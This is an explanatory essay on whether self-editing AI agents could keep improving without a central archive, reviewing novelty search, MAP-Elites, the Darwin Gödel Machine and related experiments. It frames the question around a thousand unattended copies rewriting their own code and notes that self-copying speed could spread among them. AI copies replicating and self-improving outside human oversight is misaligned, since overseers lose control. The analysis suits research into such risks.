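# Can AI agents keep improving without a central archive of past versions?

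## What an archive of stepping stones does

Evolutionary search finds designs that nobody knows how to write down directly. A program takes an existing design, copies it with a random change, tests the copy, and decides whether to copy the new version too. Engineers have used it to design antennas, robot bodies and neural networks. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents (language models with code and tools) that can rewrite their own code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

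Programs that search for many different designs usually keep an archive of past variants, including ones no longer active, that the search can consult or draw new parents from. They also have a curator, a person or program with access to the whole archive that decides what stays in it and what the search copies next.

Suppose a thousand copies of one agent run on separate machines, and each edits its own code. No common store holds their earlier versions, and nobody compares the copies to pick out the good ones. The best copy might improve year after year, with each useful edit building on the last. Or the gains might stay in separate copies and be lost. One copy might find a better way to search its files and another a better way to test its code, but each edit could vanish when its machine goes down or a later edit breaks the program. To judge which outcome is likelier, we need to know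 what an archive does for a managed search, and whether anything among the thousand machines could do the same.

### Deception and novelty search

The obvious way to search, scoring each variant by its closeness to the goal and copying the high scorers, fails when the score is deceptive, meaning that following it leads away from the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart is the most direct action, but it doesn't free them. Escaping starts with pushing them together, which seems to trap them more firmly.

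That intermediate position is a stepping stone, a variant that may score poorly itself but from which the search can later reach a better one. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) adds that stepping stones need not look more and more like the final solution and that nobody knows in advance which variants they are, which makes them hard to plan for.

Lehman and Stanley tested the problem on a simulated robot in a two-dimensional maze. A neural network steered the robot using sensors for the distance to obstacles and the direction of the goal, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the network over generations. Under ordinary selection, a robot scored higher the closer it was to the goal when time ran out. The harder of two mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one scored well, while the route to the goal first passed through places that scored much worse. Each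 run could test up to 250,000 robots. Selection by distance solved the hard maze in 3 of 40 runs (4 according to a later passage in the paper), no better than random selection, which solved it in 4.

Novelty search solved the same maze in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 robots on average. In 2008 Lehman and Stanley, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, had introduced the algorithm with the idea that novelty can stand in for stepping stones that no one can identify beforehand. The goal plays no part in the scoring. The procedure is:

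1. Run every robot in the current population and record its behaviour, which in the maze is simply the place where it ended up.
2. For each robot, find the *k* robots with the most similar behaviour, looking in both the current population and the archive.
3. Take the mean distance to those *k* neighbours as the robot's novelty.
4. If the novelty exceeds a set threshold, add the robot to the archive.
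5. Let the most novel robots reproduce with random changes, and start again. Stop if a robot happens to end at the goal.

Written out, the novelty of a robot *x* is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is its *i*-th nearest neighbour. Take a straight corridor, with *k* = 2 and earlier robots that stopped at 1, 2, 3 and 9 metres. A new robot that stops at 2.5 metres has neighbours at 2 and 3, so its novelty is 0.5. A robot that stops at 10 metres has neighbours at 9 and 3, at distances of 1 and 7, so its novelty is 4. The second robot is the likelier parent even if the goal lies at 2.6 metres. Versions of the algorithm differ at step 4: some add the most novel individuals to the archive and others add individuals at random, as *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) notes.

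Novelty search succeeded partly because Lehman and Stanley supplied two things it needs, a bounded space and a sensible description of behaviour. When they removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space, it solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the distance score. When they kept the walls but described each robot's behaviour only by its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs.

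Researchers also disagree about what the archive contributes. The usual account is that it stops the search from returning to areas it has already explored. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) argue in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* that a large archive can instead send the search back to those areas, and that this is often useful. In their simple spiral test space, the population first moved outwards. As the archive filled up with outer points, the inner ones became comparatively novel and the population moved back. Returning can help because some regions can be reached only through a rare change at one particular place, so a search may have to pass that place many times. Their examples are deliberately low-dimensional, which limits how far the explanation applies to robots or software.

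### MAP-Elites on a small grid

Novelty search ignores how good a variant is. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017) defines quality-diversity search, which does consider quality, as the search for a large collection of solutions that are as diverse and high-performing as possible. Its most popular algorithm is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in full. The user chooses a score and a few features in which solutions should differ, such as a robot's height and weight. The program divides those features into a grid of cells and fills some cells with random solutions. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of the occupant, and tests the copy for its score and features. The features determine the copy's cell. The program puts the copy there if the cell is empty or if the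 copy scores higher than the occupant, and otherwise discards it.

This example shrinks a problem analysed in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) to a size that can be worked by hand. Roads join each of three northern towns (N1 to N3) to each of four southern towns (S1 to S4), making twelve roads. A patrol posted in a town watches every road that ends there. The budget covers at most three patrols, and the score is the number of roads watched.

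The best plan posts patrols in the three northern towns and watches all twelve roads. Three patrols in the south watch nine. To get from the southern plan to the northern one, the search must cross a fitness valley, which is a stretch of worse variants. Moving one patrol north lowers the score from 9 to 8, because some roads now have a patrol at both ends. Moving a second brings it back to 9, and moving the third raises it to 12.

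The number of patrols defines the cells. At the start, the one-patrol cell holds S1 alone (score 3), and the three-patrol cell holds S1, S2 and S3 together (score 9).

| Step | Parent | Child | Score | Child's cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S1 | N1 | 4 | One patrol | Replaces S1, which scored 3 |
| 2 | S1, S2, S3 | N1, S2, S3 | 8 | Three patrols | Discarded, since the occupant scores 9 |
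| 3 | N1 | N1, N2 | 8 | Two patrols | Kept, since the cell was empty |
| 4 | N1, N2 | N1, N2, N3 | 12 | Three patrols | Replaces S1, S2, S3 |

These four changes are hand-picked, and a real run would waste many more. Steps 2 and 3 both produce a plan that scores 8, but the program discards the one with three patrols and keeps the one with two, which then leads directly to the best plan. Suppose the plans instead shared a single pool with four places, where a new plan had to beat the worst one to enter. Once plans that score 9 filled all four places, a plan that scores 8 could not enter, and the search would lose its stepping stone.

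Qian and colleagues proved that this difference can become very large. They compared MAP-Elites with a single-pool algorithm that had the same number of places, the same random choice of parents and the same mutation, and differed only in which solutions a child competes with. With *n* possible sites and *k* patrols, MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible score in an expected number of tests of order *n*²(log *n* + *k*). On some layouts, the expected number of tests the single pool needs to get much past half of the best possible score grows exponentially with *n*.

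That second figure is an average dominated by the rare runs that fall into the trap. In the proof, the probability of falling in shrinks exponentially as *n* grows, but the time needed to get out grows faster than that probability shrinks. An ordinary run may therefore never get stuck. The result also depends on a well-chosen grid, since counting the patrols happens to create a path of small steps towards a good plan.

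Mouret and Clune used MAP-Elites to evolve neural networks that recognise patterns on an eight-pixel artificial retina. The method kept networks in a grid sorted by wiring cost and by how far they split into separate modules. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites found better networks than an algorithm that selected for performance alone, even when only the single best network from each run was compared. Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen networks in the grid, and the lineages had passed through many distant regions of it. The sample is small and they called their data preliminary, but one would expect such paths if variants of one kind serve as stepping stones to another.

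### The archive's four jobs

An archive like the one in MAP-Elites keeps past variants, assesses them, protects variety, and reuses old variants as parents. A system can do some of these jobs without the others. Cully and Demiris treat storage and the choice of parents as separate modules, which a designer can combine freely.

Novelty search uses its archive only to calculate novelty. Parents come from the current population, and Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues (2021) point out in *Selection-Expansion* that a variant the algorithm does not select is lost to later generations. They contrast this with the Goal Exploration Process, which keeps every variant it has tried. It draws a random target outcome, finds the stored variant whose outcome came closest, and makes a changed copy of it. The process therefore returns to old variants constantly, without ever ranking them by performance.

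An archive can keep variants without assessing them reliably. The basic form of MAP-Elites tests each variant once, when it is new. If the test is noisy, a mediocre variant with one lucky score can hold its cell for a long time. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) describes algorithms that retest stored variants, which leaves fewer tests for new ones.

An archive can assess its contents without keeping them varied. The single pool in the patrol example stores plans, tests them and supplies parents for new ones, but it still fills up with plans of one kind. Assessment can even reduce variety. Cully and Demiris describe archives in which a new variant replaced its nearest neighbour if it scored higher. High scores were easier to reach in the middle of the range, so variants from the middle gradually displaced those at the edges, and the archive covered a narrower range.

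MAP-Elites picks parents at random, so any one variant's chance of selection falls as the archive grows. Cully and Demiris proposed choosing parents by a "curiosity score". A parent gains 1 point when its child enters the archive and loses 0.5 when the child fails to, and parents with higher scores are chosen more often. This method beat every other algorithm in their tests, but it requires a central process that tracks whether each child enters the archive, which unconnected machines do not have.

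How long an archive must keep variants is a separate question. *From Admission to Retention* (2026) studies an algorithm whose archive has a fixed capacity, and distinguishes between a variant entering the archive and still being there later. Only about 13% of offspring entered on a simulated arm task, 10% on a simulated ant and 4% on a simulated walker, and later arrivals could still displace them.

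Losing most of the archive may even help. Cully and Demiris report earlier work by Lehman and others in which MAP-Elites erased all but ten of its stored solutions every 100,000 generations. In some set-ups it ended with 20% more cells filled and 50% higher average quality. This is mildly encouraging for dispersed copies, which would lose old versions all the time. But after each erasure the program went on testing, sorting and choosing parents as before, so the result shows only that a search can survive losing stored solutions while a curator still does those other three jobs.

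### Populations, lineages and logs

The scattered copies would have several things that resemble an archive. The first is a population, meaning the variants now active. A variant stays in the population only as long as it or its descendants keep running. In the patrol grid, the plan N1, N2 stays available until a better two-patrol plan replaces it, even if it never produces another child. The distinction between population and archive is less clear in MAP-Elites, because it draws every parent from the grid. Mouret and Clune describe it as having "only an archive".

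A lineage is a chain of variants, each made by changing the one before. The best patrol plan's lineage includes S1, N1 and N2, in that order, but S1 is no longer in the grid because the program overwrote it at step 1. An agent that edits its own code likewise carries forward what it inherited. If its latest edit turns out to be a mistake, it can go back only if a person or program saved the previous version.

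A log records past candidates but does not influence the search. Mouret and Clune recorded every candidate from the algorithms they compared with MAP-Elites, and later picked out the best one in each cell to draw comparable maps. The algorithms themselves never used those maps. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) describes a novelty search that keeps both an archive, which guides the search, and a fuller database, which does not affect it. A thousand disks of old backups are also a log, and they become an archive when some process reads them and starts new copies from what it finds.

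### What counts as improvement

Improvement is cumulative when new gains build on earlier ones that were kept, so that later variants can do what no early variant could have reached in one step. Suppose a much better agent needs three specific edits, each with a one in a thousand chance of appearing in any attempt. A copy that keeps every edit it finds, in any order, needs about 1,800 attempts on average to collect all three. If nothing carries over between attempts, all three must appear in the same attempt, which happens on average once in a billion attempts. Even a thousand copies working in parallel would then need an average of a million attempts each.

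The best of a thousand copies will also look good partly by chance, because it was picked from so many tries. To show that improvement was cumulative, researchers would need to demonstrate that the best copy relies on edits from earlier stages and could not have been produced directly from the original.

Each copy in the example keeps its own code, so it already does part of the archive's first job. That is enough when every edit helps by itself. Keeping its own code helps much less in a fitness valley, like the one between the southern and northern patrol plans, where a copy has to get worse before it can get better and may not survive that long.

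Finally, a copy can get better at a task or at persisting and spreading. In evolutionary computing, "fitness" normally means a score for progress towards an objective, while in nature, as Lehman and Stanley note, it means the ability to survive and reproduce. A curator links the two by copying the variants that do well at the task. Without a curator, an edit spreads if it leads to more running copies. A change that halves the time an agent needs to copy itself could spread through the thousand machines whether or not the agent writes better software. Skill at the task would spread only where it helped a copy to last, for example because people keep useful programs running and delete the rest.

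Computer worlds with no goal beyond survival and reproduction already exist. In Tierra, where small programs compete for the resources of a virtual computer, parasites evolved, followed by hosts immune to them. In Lehman and Stanley's reading, Tierra and similar systems all eventually struggled to keep producing anything new.

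## The Darwin Gödel Machine with and without its archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine searches for better coding agents by letting agents rewrite their own code, and it keeps an archive of the versions they produce. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also ran it without the archive. That comparison is directly relevant to the thousand separate machines, although the setups differ in several important ways.

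The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for practical software, so the Darwin version makes the change and then tests the result on programming tasks.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a trained model and a scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the scaffold and keeps the same trained language model, or base model. Its first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them whole.

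### From parent to child

The program repeats five steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive, which at the start holds only the first agent.
2. Diagnose a failure. A separate language model reads the parent's code, the record of a task the parent failed, and the hidden tests for that task. It then describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a programmer.
3. Let the parent carry out that request on its own code. The edited version is the child.
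4. Test the child on ten programming tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents get a longer test.
5. Store the child if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

Each run had 80 iterations, and each iteration produced one child. The parent does the editing in step 3, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption of the design.

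Any child that can still edit code enters the archive and stays available for the rest of the run, even if it scores far below its parent. Unlike a new solution in MAP-Elites, it does not have to outscore an existing one.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages. Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.0% to 38.0% on Polyglot. Some of the edits were quite ordinary, such as letting agents view selected lines of a file or replace a piece of text without rewriting everything around it. One edit made the agent try again if its first attempt had changed nothing or had changed only the test files.

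These gains also carried over to a different base model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The improvements are in the agent's code, so a copy of the agent would keep them without the archive.

### How the program picks a parent

Each agent in the archive has a weight, which depends on its score and on how many working children it already has:

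$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks that agent *i* solved and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Agents with a perfect score cannot be selected because they have no failures left to diagnose.

For example, an archive might hold two agents. The first solved half of its tasks and has four working children. Its first factor is 0.5 and its second is 1/5, so its weight is 0.1. The second agent solved a fifth of its tasks and has no children. Its first factor is about 0.047 and its second is 1, so its weight is about 0.047. The program picks the first agent with a probability of 68% and the second with 32%.

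With no children, the stronger agent would have had a 91% chance of becoming the parent. Its lead shrinks with each working child, and after ten the weaker agent is more likely to be chosen. An agent that scores poorly therefore still becomes a parent eventually.

Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it only counts an agent's children, whereas novelty search measures how much one agent differs from another. The bonus also works in the opposite direction to Cully and Demiris's curiosity score, which favours parents whose children enter the archive. The program helps preserve variety by spreading its attempts over many parents.

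The agents can rewrite their tools and their way of working, but they cannot change the rules for storing agents and choosing parents, which stay fixed as the agents improve.

### Taking the archive away

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions:

| Version | Parent of the next child | Who edits the code | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any stored agent, by weight | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
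| Always branching from the best | The highest scorer so far | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed modifying agent | Any stored agent, by weight | The first agent, every time | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The latest working agent | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. It kept one agent at a time and replaced it with its child whenever the child could still edit code, even if the child scored worse. Otherwise, the program discarded the child and the parent tried again.

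This change removed the memory of old versions and also stopped test scores from affecting which agent became the next parent, though the program still tested each child. Of the archive's four jobs, only a crude form of assessment remained, the check that a child could still edit code. A bad edit could therefore do lasting harm, because the weakened agent made the next edit.

The version that always branches from the best agent so far helps separate these effects. It would need to store only that agent and its score. On SWE-bench, it scored 16.7 points higher than the version without an archive, and the full system scored 10.3 points higher still. On Polyglot, the two differences were 16 and 8 points. Taken at face value, these results mean that most of the benefit came from being able to go back to the best version so far, and a smaller part from trying the others.

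That is encouraging for a copy on its own machine. It could save a backup, test each edit, and restore the backup if the edit made things worse. Ren and colleagues describe a learning system from the 1990s that reversed its own changes by backtracking. The difficult part is testing the edits. EURISKO, a 1980s program that Ren and colleagues also describe, rewrote its own problem-solving rules but depended heavily on its user to judge the results and remove the unproductive ones.

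The archive also affected how often editing worked. In the full system, 51.3% of the children (41 of 80) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (26 of 80) in the version without an archive. After a failure, the version without an archive could fall back on its last working agent, whereas an agent that edits itself in place with no backup would stop.

In the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, two children, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents but had later descendants that beat every earlier agent. A search that always branched from the best agent would have abandoned both children, so they look like the stepping stones that an archive is meant to save. But this evidence comes from one lineage in one run, and the scores are noisy. The score of an agent that solves 40% of 60 tasks on average can vary between tests with a standard deviation of up to about 6 points,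 so a small dip may not be a real loss of ability.

The size of the archive's effect is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but these repeat runs did not include the reduced versions. The full system also cost more to run, at about $22,000 on SWE-bench compared with about $10,000 for a run without the archive or with a fixed modifying agent. Testing probably accounts for much of the difference. A test on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing 41 working children would cost about $14,000 and testing 26 would cost about $9,000. The full system got more information about the agents it had made, though it did not get more attempts.

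### The repeat in Hyperagents

In the original system, people wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures, and the agents could not change them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made those instructions editable, so that an agent could change the procedure that produces its successors. It then repeated the comparison on two tasks outside programming. In the first, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a paper. In the second, they wrote reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search they wrote rewards for walking, and in the final test they wrote rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible.

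Each method had five runs of 100 iterations. The table gives median scores on the final tests, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed modifying agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The full system beat the version without an archive on both tasks, and both differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence that the archive helps is therefore fairly good, and it now extends beyond programming. How much the archive helps is much less clear, because the results of the runs without it varied widely.

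At least one of the five paper-review runs must have scored about 0.560, because the interval on the median reaches that high. On the robot task, at least one run must have reached about 0.348, the same score as a hand-written reward function that aimed directly at the test measure. A single lineage can therefore sometimes improve without an archive. On paper review, however, the first agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, and guessing in the right format would score about 0.5 on an even mix of accepted and rejected papers, so the best run may have learned little more than the format.

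Some of the agents in the full system also began to keep their own records. One wrote code to track its scores over time, and another stored notes about earlier generations. In one note, an agent wrote that generation 55 had been the most accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh, that generation 64 had been better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. A lineage can carry this kind of history in its own files. But the scores in the notes came from the program that ran the search, so a copy working alone would need another way to tell which of its versions had been better.

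The improved procedures also worked on a new task. Zhang and colleagues took agents from the paper-review and robot runs and set them to improve a program that grades solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. After 50 iterations, the best results had a median score of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for searches that started with the original agent. Transferring only the part that edits other agents gave almost the same result, 0.620. The transferred agents kept their skill at making improvements without the old archive. However, the new search built its own archive, so the experiment does not show that this skill is enough without one.

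### One lineage is not a population

In both experiments, the version without an archive was a single lineage with one current agent. Neither experiment included many such lineages running in parallel, with or without a way for the better ones to spread.

The difference could be large. If one lineage in a hundred happens to avoid serious mistakes long enough to become much better, an experiment with five runs would most likely show no successes, while a thousand copies would be expected to produce ten. A median is a sensible summary of how a method usually performs, but in a population the rare successes may matter more if they survive and leave further copies.

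On the other hand, even the version without an archive had help that scattered copies would lack. People had chosen the tasks, written the tests and kept them fixed. In the original experiment, the model that diagnosed failures could read the hidden tests, and the program removed every child that could no longer edit code. A copy on an unattended machine might have no reliable measure of its own progress. The experiments cannot settle whether a population of scattered copies would improve, because they included this outside support and left out the advantage of numbers.

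### Useful changes stuck in separate branches

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each child has one parent and learns only from that parent's record, so the archive can keep good ideas from different branches without combining them. If one branch develops a better search tool and another develops a better way to check its work, both improvements remain in the archive, but no agent has both unless one branch reinvents the other's.

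*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) changed this by letting parents share their experience. The system still keeps an archive. It picks two parents at a time based on each agent's score multiplied by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those of its four closest neighbours. Each parent then supplies its past edits, its attempt at a task it failed, and the record of what went wrong. Both parents read all of this before editing their own code, and each produces one child.

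With the same total number of agents, the shared version scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a version modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, it scored 88.3%, compared with 68.3%. These runs used newer base models than the 2025 experiment, so the scores are comparable only within each pair.

Weng and colleagues traced nine useful tools through the two SWE-bench runs. The best agent in the sharing system had eight of them, and the best agent in the other system had five. The second agent's four missing tools were in other branches of its system's archive. The best sharing agent also drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for the other agent. Part of this second difference follows from the design, since a child that reads two parents' records will naturally draw on more ancestors.

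Sharing also made repairs faster. Weng and colleagues put a bug into one agent's code and paired it with a healthy agent, which gave it an example of working code. Over five trials, the faulty agent needed 1.4 rounds of editing on average to fix the bug, compared with 5 rounds for an agent working alone.

In the main comparison, the sharing system also chose its parents by a different rule, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from sharing alone. The stranded tools are more informative because they show that a search can find and store something useful but still fail to use it in its best agent.

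### A population that can do more than any member

*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ability stays scattered in this way. It compared the number of tasks solved by at least one agent in a population with the number solved by the best single agent. In one run of Group-Evolving Agents, the population solved 9 more of the 60 tasks than its best member, a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap averaged 14.2 points over two runs on SWE-bench and 14.4 points over three runs on Polyglot. In all three Polyglot runs, the agents between them solved every task, while the best agents solved 54, 51 and 49.

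Their own method, Population-Centered Evolution, uses the records of every agent instead of only those of the chosen parents. When a parent fails a task, another agent compares how all the earlier agents handled it and writes a short summary of how many succeeded, what seems to separate the successes from the failures, and which files to look at. On one SWE-bench task, 6 of the 17 recorded attempts succeeded, 10 changed nothing, and 1 changed only the tests. The comparison helped the parent find that it could finish without checking whether it had changed anything. Its child added that check and a limited number of repair attempts.

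This method reduced the average gap to 10.0 points on SWE-bench and 0.6 on Polyglot. On tasks not used in the search, the best Polyglot agent solved 97.0%, compared with 90.3% for the best agent from Group-Evolving Agents. In another Polyglot test, Yan and colleagues gave the parent a separate summary of each agent's attempt, without comparing the attempts. The best agent then solved 56 of the 60 tasks, compared with 59 or 60 in the versions that included some comparison across the population. Most of these variants had only one run, but the results suggest that comparing attempts mattered more than the amount of material.

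The runs also show how valuable an old agent can be as a parent. In one Polyglot run, an agent from the second round that solved 42 tasks was a parent of all 16 later children, four of which solved 59. A system that kept only its latest agent would have lost this parent early. But reusing one parent is not enough by itself. A run of Group-Evolving Agents used one early agent as a parent of 14 of its 16 later children, and its best child solved only 54 tasks.

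Some of the gap between a population's combined score and its best member's score is luck. If 20 identical agents each have a 10% chance of solving a task, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will solve it. Yan and colleagues' retests show a similar effect. They tested one unchanged agent five times on the same 60 Polyglot tasks. It solved between 53 and 57 each time, but across the five tests it solved every task at least once, so its combined score was 5 percentage points above its best single score. A full run combines the results of about 20 agents, so luck could account for a good part of a 15-point gap.

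The part that is not due to luck matters for scattered copies because nobody can use the combined score. Someone who runs one copy gets only what that copy can do. If a thousand copies have each learned something different, their combined ability may look impressive to an observer who can see all the results, even though each copy is only a little better than the original.

It also slows later progress. For example, a third improvement might work only in an agent that combines one copy's better file search with the other's better testing. If the two copies can read each other's code, one can take the missing part directly. Otherwise, one must rediscover it before either can start on the third improvement.

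Copies might not need a central archive to exchange such things. In Group-Evolving Agents, each exchange involved only two parents, and useful tools still spread to the best agent. But a central program picked those two from the whole archive and gave each the other's records. Scattered copies would have to find each other, work out which of the other's changes were worth taking, and fit them into their own code, which would have diverged from the other's.

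## Novelty search, POET and coevolution with a reduced archive or none

The Darwin Gödel Machine runs without an archive also had no population. In experiments with simulated robots, some researchers removed the archive from novelty search but kept a population of hundreds of robots. Others designed searches in which the robots' environment partly replaces the archive. These populations are closer to a thousand scattered copies than the Darwin Gödel Machine is, although a central program still runs each population.

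### Novelty search with only a living population

The simplest way to drop the archive from novelty search is to compare each robot only with others in the current population.

Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (2015), compared three versions of novelty search on robots that had to find their way through a maze. One version had no archive, another stored the six most novel robots of each generation, and the third stored six at random. The population always had 200 robots. Each version ran 30 times in each of six mazes, and the comparison covered six values of *k*, the number of neighbours that count towards a robot's novelty.

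With *k* = 5, the version without an archive solved the mazes about as often as the best versions with one. Its success rate was nearly the same as that of the best novelty-based archive (p = 0.91). It also did not differ significantly from that of the best random archive (p = 0.09), though a modest advantage is still possible.

Without an archive, success fell as *k* increased. It was lowest at *k* = 199, where a robot's novelty is its average distance from every other robot. This may be because a large *k* pushes the population towards the edges, even when there are gaps in the middle. Suppose five robots stop at 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10 metres along a corridor. With *k* = 1, the robot at 5 metres is the most novel, because its nearest neighbour is 4 metres away. With *k* = 4, novelty is the average distance from all the others, so the robots at the two ends are the most novel, at 6.25 metres,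 and the one in the middle is the least novel, at 4.5.

In the version without an archive, the 200 active robots are the only record of past exploration, so an area counts as new again once they have all left it. This may do little harm in a small maze, where there are few areas to lose track of. The published success rates are averages over the six mazes, so they do not show whether the archive mattered more in the hardest ones.

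Salehi and colleagues found a case where forgetting costs more. In their spiral test space, a population of 30 started at one point and had to spread along the whole curve without an archive. They tried four set-ups, with 20 runs of 1,000 generations each. The population covered the full spiral in only one of them, which met two conditions:

- The program measured distance along the curve. A straight line makes two points on neighbouring turns look close together even if the route between them is long, so variants on the tightly packed inner turns seem less novel than they are.
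- Random changes were equally likely to move a variant inwards or outwards. In the more natural way of encoding the spiral, they tended to move it outwards.

With an unlimited archive, the search covered the spiral even when it met neither condition. Archives of 50, 100 or 200 variants were too small, and the search needed more than 1,000 to succeed reliably. Salehi and colleagues also tried a larger population with no archive, using the same amount of computation. This did worse than a search that could draw parents from an archive, although that search was slow too.

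The result is discouraging for scattered copies, because nobody knows the true distance between two versions of an agent and we have no reason to expect its edits to be unbiased. However, a spiral has only one route between any two points. Salehi and colleagues point out that spaces with more dimensions usually have many routes, so a population might return more easily to an area it had left.

### A network that recognises familiar behaviour

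The same researchers (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) had already tried, in *BR-NS*, to replace the archive with something that does not grow. They took earlier archive-free experiments as evidence that an archive makes novelty scores more reliable and exploration more even, and they wanted to keep those benefits without storing any examples.

Their method uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and it turns each behaviour into an arbitrary list of numbers. The other learns to produce the same list for every behaviour the search has seen. The novelty of a behaviour *b* is the squared difference between their outputs:

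$$\text{novelty}(b)=\lVert f(b)-g(b)\rVert^2$$

Here *f* is the fixed network and *g* is the one that learns. If a behaviour has come up often in the search, *g* has been trained to match *f* on it, so the difference is small. An unfamiliar behaviour usually produces a larger difference. After each generation, the program trains *g* on the latest behaviours and then deletes them.

In a maze, the method reached every area but took slightly longer than novelty search with an archive. In a second task, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to visit three parts of a larger maze. The program described each route with 32 numbers, which allows for far more behaviours than an archive of a few thousand can cover. With archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 examples, behaviours that the search had already seen began to look novel again. This happened less with the trained network, which also calculated novelty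 about four times faster than the largest archive. Despite this forgetting, every version found a successful route within the first hundred generations, though each had only three runs.

BR-NS stores its memory in the weights of the second network. This memory can show that a behaviour is familiar, but it cannot be used to recover the robot that produced it. It therefore helps protect variety but does not return old variants to the search. A scattered copy could carry such a network because the network's size stays fixed. In BR-NS, however, one network learns from the whole population. A copy that trained its own would recognise only its own past behaviour, unless it also learned from others.

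### How POET changes the task with the agent

All of these searches used a fixed maze or test space, but POET creates new tasks as its agents improve. Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber AI Labs introduced it in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* and tested it on a simulated two-legged walker that crosses obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. Each course has its own agent, a neural network that controls the walker.

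The search starts with one pair, a flat course and an untrained network, and repeats these steps:

1. Train each agent a little on its own course. The program tests 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts its weights towards the ones that score well.
2. At intervals, create new courses. A course can be a parent if its agent scores at least 200 on it, and the program makes copies with random changes to the obstacles.
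3. Discard new courses that are too hard or too easy. The agent inherited from the parent course must score between 50 and 300 on the new one. For comparison, an agent solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230.
4. Give priority to the most novel of the remaining courses, and admit a limited number.
5. At intervals, test each agent on the other active courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident one, a copy of the visitor replaces it.
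6. If there are more than 20 pairs, remove the oldest.

POET solved courses that direct training could not. When Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on three of POET's hard courses, none scored above 40. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling. Training on a planned series of increasingly difficult courses did better and often reached the easiest of the targets, but it failed to reach the harder ones, even with as much computation as POET had used.

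Step 5, the transfer of agents between courses, was essential. In each of three full runs, courses received about 19,000 rounds of visiting agents, and in roughly half of those rounds a visitor replaced the course's own agent. Each run solved at least one course in the hardest category, where the gaps, stumps and roughness all far exceeded those in the standard version of the test. Wang and colleagues then did three more runs without transfer, and none of them solved a course in that category.

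In one run, the agent on the flat course had learned to move forward in a crouch. The program copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. The program later copied the standing agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one, and further training raised its score to 349. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the crouching agent for 3,000 more iterations on flat ground alone, it never learned to stand and reached only 309.

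### What POET remembers

Most of POET's memory is in its living population. New courses descend only from active courses, and visiting agents come only from active pairs. When the program removes a pair, neither the course nor the agent can return. A skill lasts only if an agent that has it is still active on some course.

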